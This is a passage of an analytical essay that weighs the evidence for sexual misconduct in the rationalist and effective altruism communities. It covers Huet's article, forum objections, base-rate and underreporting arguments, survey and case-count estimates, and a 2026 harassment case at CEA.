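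Institutions also protect valuable men for many reasons. A university may not want to lose a famous professor, and a church may fear a scandal. CFAR's panel praised Dill in the language of strategy and agency, but a parish could have praised a popular priest in a similar way.

Unlike these explanations, AI-doom belief can excuse misconduct of any severity. A film studio can weigh a complaint against a film, but someone who thinks a researcher may help prevent extinction can weigh it against everyone alive and everyone who might ever live, so no injury to one woman will seem large enough to matter. This is the best argument for Huet's thesis, and the peers who compared misconduct with an AI apocalypse seem to have reasoned this way.

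Brennan's essay allows a rough comparison between groups that shared the belief. Many rationalists expect AI to cause extinction without a heroic effort to stop it, yet Brennan finds the community as a whole "remarkably functional". The groups that went wrong tended to cut themselves off and to hold tense conversations about their members' psychology that could last ten hours. At Benton House, the first rationalist group house, Blume also felt he was doing something very important. But when Brennan asked people from healthier groups like it about daily life, one person talked about learning to drive and getting a first programming job. A belief held in both kinds of group can't by itself explain why some turned harmful, although it may have made things worse in groups that were already closed and unequal. Brennan's evidence is also limited, because the essay draws on only ten interviews,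 some of them with Brennan's former partners or clients, and covers coercive groups rather than sexual misconduct in general.

### The gender ratio

Women in a mostly male community may face more harassment even if its men are no worse than others. A commenter on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum illustrated this by supposing that 1% of men harass women. A group of 1,000 people that is 10% women would then have 900 men, 9 of them harassers, and 100 women, or 0.09 harassers per woman. An evenly split group of the same size would have 5 harassers and 500 women, or 0.01 harassers per woman, a ninefold difference.

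More generally, if a fraction *h* of men harass and women make up a fraction *p* of the group, the number of harassers per woman is *h*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Another commenter estimated that effective altruism has about one woman for every two men, which gives twice as many harassers per woman as in an evenly split group. In a rationalist group with 10% women, the share of men who harass would have to be one-ninth of the usual share for women to face no more harassers each than in an evenly split group.

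The commenter assumes that the share of harassers is the same everywhere, that only men harass and only women are targets, and that people mix evenly. Even then, nine times as many harassers per woman means nine times the risk only if each harasser approaches a fixed number of women, however many are present. If each harasser approached every woman in the group, each woman would face 9 harassers rather than 5, and her risk would be 1.8 times as high. The real figure is probably between the two, since a persistent harasser at a small party has fewer women to approach but may bother each of them more.

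Either way, the calculation could explain why women experience more harassment without involving the men's beliefs about AI. It can't explain why friends turned on a woman after she complained, or why they told her she was harming AI safety.

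## Objections to the article and the evidence on how common misconduct is

On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, readers posted long extracts from Huet's feature. The LessWrong poster predicted "minimization and denial". Many LessWrong users voted the post down, and several called the article misleading or worse. Effective altruists were more sympathetic on the whole, though they also argued about whether the article was fair. One AI researcher wrote on LessWrong that she had experienced abuse in these communities, that the comments made it more painful, and that she no longer wanted to visit the site.

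A defender of the downvotes said that LessWrong had discussed these cases at length when they first came out, and that a hostile article was the worst possible occasion for reopening them. In November 2022, according to TIME, one commenter had similarly objected that Gopalakrishnan's post would "pollute the epistemic environment". But newcomers had not seen the earlier discussions. One LessWrong user said a couple of women had told her they avoided the in-person community because they expected it to tolerate bad behaviour. Another considered writing an honest history of abuse in the community, and said people had held back for fear that journalists would quote them out of context.

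### Missing dates and bans

A reader who lived in a group house complained that Huet gave no dates for most incidents, which made old misconduct look current. The reader also said Huet made it seem that the men had faced no consequences, when Dill was not allowed into that house and another man was barred from Slate Star Codex meetups.

Huet does date the accusations against Dill to 2018 and Taylor's hospitalization to 2017, and she reports that CFAR banned Dill. The reader also believed that no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade, but Taylor's came less than six years before the feature. The complaint is stronger about Joseph's dinner, which TIME had dated to 2018, because CEA had long barred a man who resembled TIME's description. That ban would have mattered to a woman deciding whether to attend a conference.

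Defenders of the article replied that bans had not kept out the man commenters believed was Joseph's dinner companion. In 2020 a volunteer in Israel invited him to speak at an online meetup for Slate Star Codex readers, although Scott Alexander had barred him from such events. Nobody objected when the talk was announced on LessWrong. One user explained that meetup organizers had no reliable way of hearing about a ban.

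Some people also wanted him back. A senior figure at CFAR apologised for her part in excluding him, which she had come to think was partly a response to his criticism of the community, and wrote that he belonged on its "include" list. As late as February 2022, a fund for work on humanity's long-term survival listed him among the people who could recommend grants. A LessWrong user involved with the fund put his initial budget at $200,000 and thought the arrangement reasonable. The user did not want him in the community but had seen no credible evidence of sexual abuse. He could therefore be unwelcome at one gathering and a guest or an adviser elsewhere, though none of this shows whether the allegations are true.

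Critics also pointed out that in the cases they recognised, the community had eventually acted. An effective altruist replied that those cases may be unrepresentative, because a woman who met retaliation has more reason to hide identifying details than one whose community supported her. The anonymous cases could be the ones in which people behaved worst. Another commenter noted that some anonymous women may never have complained to the community, and that others may have received support and still want to speak. So readers can't tell from the cases they recognise whether the community handled the anonymous ones well or badly.

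People agreed on the facts of the Dill case but disagreed about what to conclude from them. CFAR kept Dill until there was a public outcry. One commenter thought this reflected badly on its leaders but well on everyone who had protested. Another replied that many of the people with bad judgment had stayed in positions of power.

One man wrote that Bryk, a source for the article, had invented a sexual allegation about him and repeated it to journalists, if he remembered correctly. He said readers should discount anything she said without independent support, but he offered no evidence beyond his own denial. Even if he is right, the account Huet attributes to Bryk by name is about a condescending remark, and the more serious allegations from other named women don't depend on it.

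### Each forum sends the article to the other

Effective altruists complained that Huet had blamed them for what rationalists did. One asked the Effective Altruism Forum's moderators to pin a notice saying that the article was mainly about rationalists and directing readers to LessWrong. When a LessWrong user suggested that the article might be more relevant on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone replied, "As an EA, please don't try and pin this on us."

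One woman who dealt only with effective altruists wrote that the way men in the feature talked about women felt very familiar. She cited the word "ratbait", which a rationalist in Huet's article used when introducing a woman to another rationalist. She said she had not experienced sexual harassment in effective altruism, but its casual sexism had demoralised her.

### Women's testimony on both sides

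Other women disagreed with Huet based on their own experience. An AI-alignment researcher wrote on LessWrong that she had never encountered anything even close to sexual misconduct in the community and thought the article was extremely biased. She acknowledged that this might be because she was not young and attractive. A woman in effective altruism, herself a survivor of sexual assault, had reported several men over five years and thought the movement handled reports better than other places. She was tired of seeing women's positive accounts count for less than old scandals.

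On the other side, a woman from outside the Bay Area wrote that high-status men in both movements had exploited her and used the idea of saving the world to manipulate her. Another female AI researcher said the situation in the rationalist community was bad, "as it is everywhere to some degree".

The disagreement continued in 2026. One woman wrote that men had made advances to her at more than half of the roughly ten effective altruist conferences she attended, through flirtatious messages or meetings that turned personal. She could not recall this happening at any of about 20 other professional conferences. Another woman, who works in Washington, said groping by drunk older men was normal at work events there. When something similar happened to her at an AI-policy event with links to effective altruism, she found the organisers more helpful than she would have expected in her industry.

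These accounts can all be true. If one woman in ten experiences serious misconduct, the other nine can honestly say they have not. Abusers also tend to pick isolated or inexperienced women, as one commenter told the alignment researcher, and may be charming to their colleagues. The women who spoke up on the forums were not a random sample, so counting them on each side would not show how common misconduct is.

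### Cardiologists and Chinese robbers

Several critics answered Huet with Scott Alexander's 2015 essay "Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers". China has more than a billion people, so if only one in a thousand were a robber, a hostile writer could describe a million real Chinese robbers without showing that Chinese people rob more than anyone else. Alexander makes the same point with news stories about crimes by cardiologists, which together make an ordinary profession look sinister. To show that a group is unusually bad, a writer needs to compare its rate of misconduct with the base rate, which is the rate of the same misconduct in a comparable population.

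Huet called abuse "distressingly common" but did not quite claim that it was more common than elsewhere. The comparison still matters because she attributed the abuse to the community's beliefs. As one LessWrong user pointed out, if rationalists behave like other groups with similar members, there is no excess of misconduct for belief in AI doom to explain. That belief could still explain how people responded to complaints, and Huet has better evidence about those responses.

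Another critic argued that the article should not change anyone's estimate of how common misconduct is, because journalists would have written the same article if the rate had been half or twice as high. This goes too far, because a reporter would struggle to find five women with allegations of assault or misconduct if there were almost none. Alexander's example also depends on an enormous population, and the Berkeley scene is small.

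Five accounts give almost no indication of how common misconduct was. Suppose 400 women took part in the scene over the years Huet covered. If the five were half of the women with similar experiences, there were 10 such women, or 2.5%. If they were one in twenty, there were 100, or 25%. Nobody knows what share Huet found or how many women took part.

### Underreporting and the women who left

Defenders of the article replied that sexual misconduct is heavily underreported, so the published cases were probably a small fraction of the total. Many women tell no one, or only a therapist or a friend, and a newspaper cannot pay for an endless search. One LessWrong user objected that underreporting happens everywhere. If the true rate is *r* and the share of cases that people report is *s*, the recorded rate is *r* × *s*, so underreporting does not change the ratio between two groups' recorded rates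 when *s* is the same in both.

Women among Huet's sources described being ostracized and losing work after they complained, which is a reason to think *s* was low in their circles. The same user suggested that rationalists' habit of speaking plainly might raise it. Neither side had measured it. A change in *s* alone can mislead. For example, after Durham University in England made sexual assault easier to report, it ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported assaults for several years.

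Surveys of current members also miss women who left after a bad experience. Someone suggested that women who think AI safety is vital might instead stay and put up with more than they would at a hobby club. Both effects matter more for surveys than for Huet's article, since a journalist can look for people who have left.

Some readers thought the comparison was irrelevant. Effective altruists and rationalists hope to do better than the average community, and one reader said they should aim for "excellence" in handling misconduct too. This reader found the stories useful even if they changed nobody's estimate of the rate, because they described how the misconduct happened and where the response had failed. On LessWrong, a critic compared demands for an investigation to the baseless claim that Democratic Party staff traffic children, which gains credibility when anyone takes it seriously. Another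 user pointed out that the accusers in Huet's article had belonged to these circles themselves.

In comments on *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans...* (Low, Oak and Grabowski, 2023), readers asked whether CEA's Community Health team would be gentler with a man whose work it valued. The team replied that his work would make no difference if the team had good reason to believe he had committed a serious offence such as assault. It had made about five exceptions among thousands of conference applications over seven years, for instance when a victim did not want action taken.

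If a complaint was minor or a rumour unconfirmed, and an admissions team or grantmaker still saw a lot of value in giving the person an opportunity, the Community Health team would try to reduce the risk, perhaps by talking to him about his behaviour. This policy is much milder than the one Huet's sources described, but it does let a person's usefulness affect the outcome of a complaint, which is risky when a pattern of abuse first appears as a few minor complaints.

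### What the surveys and case counts measure

Alexander had asked about sexual harassment in his 2018 survey of Slate Star Codex readers. Of the 99 women who identified as effective altruists, 18% said they had been sexually harassed at work at some point in their lives, compared with 20% of 270 other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. Among men, 2.1% of 683 effective altruists and 2.9% of 4,940 others admitted to harassing someone at work. None of the differences was statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true rate of workplace harassment could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 points lower to 7 points higher for women who were effective altruists than for other women.

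Alexander then looked at Californians, who were more likely to work or socialise with other effective altruists. In this group the result reversed, and women in effective altruism were more likely than other women to report harassment on many measures. The women in effective altruism were younger and more often bisexual or polyamorous. Adjusting for sexuality and polyamory did not remove the gap, and he did not adjust for age. The samples were very small, and he doubted that they supported a conclusion either way.

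More basically, the survey is a poor test of Huet's claim because it asked about harassment anywhere over a lifetime, and much of that must have happened outside effective altruism. The comparison group also read a central rationalist blog, so similar rates in the two groups would not show that the rate among rationalists is normal.

In *EA sexual harassment* (May 2026), Young estimated the rate of sexual misconduct from the cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's Community Health team handled in 2021. He judged that three to six of the team's approximately 19 cases clearly involved sexual misconduct, and divided these by estimates of the movement's size, from 4,700 to 10,000 people. The resulting rate ranges from 0.03% (three cases among 10,000 people) to 0.13% (six among 4,700). He compared this range with figures from Harvard, Stanford and MIT, and with a workplace survey.

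| Measure | Rate per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CEA's Community Health team | 0.03–0.13% | Reports that Young classed as sexual misconduct |
| Three universities, disclosures | 0.6–2% | Reports to the offices that handle sexual misconduct |
| Three universities, formal investigations | 0.09–0.17% | Cases that those offices formally investigated |
| US women at work | about 1–5% | Survey answers, converted from a lifetime figure of 35% |

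Young concluded that the evidence did not show effective altruism to be unusually bad, and asked for more data. One commenter objected that his comparison was like comparing poverty rates between countries that define poverty differently. Universities and CEA use different definitions, and a university's office covers people who study and often live on its campus. An effective altruist may complain to an employer or a local organiser instead of CEA. The woman who described advances at more than half of her conferences had reported none of them, partly because she was unsure of the movement's rules.

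Young thought the proposed corrections would raise his figure less than tenfold. Ten times his range is 0.3% to 1.3%, which overlaps with the universities' disclosure rates. That is consistent with his doubt that effective altruism is worse, but it doesn't support the claim that it is better. His count also covers a worldwide movement, and neither he nor Alexander measured misconduct in the Bay Area rationalist scene, the subject of most of Huet's new allegations.

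Better data on effective altruism may exist but have not been published. Catherine Low and colleagues announced their study of women's experiences in February 2023, three weeks before Huet's feature, and said they were open to finding that things were really bad or not all that bad. They interviewed about 40 people and analysed existing surveys. A reader later asked for news under Low's post and was told that the team had written a long internal document and shared recommendations with several organisations, but that "bureaucratic reasons" had kept a write-up off the forum.

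In *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (December 2023), Moss invited effective altruists to take a survey on sexual harassment that CEA had requested. The survey was due to close on 1 January 2024, and its results do not appear to be public as of December 2026. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers reported results from its companion survey in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (March 2024), finding that average satisfaction with the movement had slipped from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10.

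### The 2026 case at CEA

In early 2026 Frances, a former member of CEA's events team, published an account of sexual harassment there. She had survived a rape, unrelated to her work, in the summer of 2024. That November a colleague wrote a document that included a sexualised description of the rape, speculation about her mental health, and an account of his attempts to ask her out. He sent it to human resources, the chief executive and three others. It eventually reached at least 11 people at an organisation of about 50, and for nine months none of the managers who had it acted to protect her. She learned of it only because one recipient told her informally.

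Frances filed a complaint in August 2025. An outside lawyer found that the document amounted to harassment, but CEA's own legal team had conducted the interviews, and Frances had not seen the document. CEA kept the colleague on and ordered the two to avoid contact in their shared office, suggesting measures such as designated walking paths and assigned meal times. Frances resigned and appealed to the board. A second external investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

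By then Frances had told the board that she planned to write about the case. The colleague left, CEA hired an experienced human-resources manager, and she and CEA reached a settlement that left her free to speak. In a public reply, CEA's chief executive apologised and admitted that CEA had made serious mistakes. He said the document had come in as a complaint about a colleague's behaviour, and that staff had focused on that and failed to recognise how harmful the rest was. Frances answered that a document shared with 11 people was hardly a confidential complaint.

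The case is strong evidence of institutional failure, because it rests on two external reviews and CEA's own admission. As in the Dill case, an organisation acted decisively only when publicity had arrived or was imminent. But the case does not test Huet's thesis about AI-doom belief, because in the public accounts nobody excused the document by appealing to AI risk. CEA told the second investigator that its staff valued very candid conversation with their managers, but he did not accept this as a mitigating factor.

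It also illustrates a weakness in counts like Young's. Frances had contacted the Community Health team soon after she heard about the document, and as she understood it, the team tried to help but CEA told it to stay out of a human-resources matter. A similar case could easily be missing from the team's figures. She commented under Young's post that she would rather make events safer than ask whether they were worse than average. In June 2025 she had written that she did not think effective altruism was particularly sexist or particularly free of sexism, but by May 2026 she was no longer sure.
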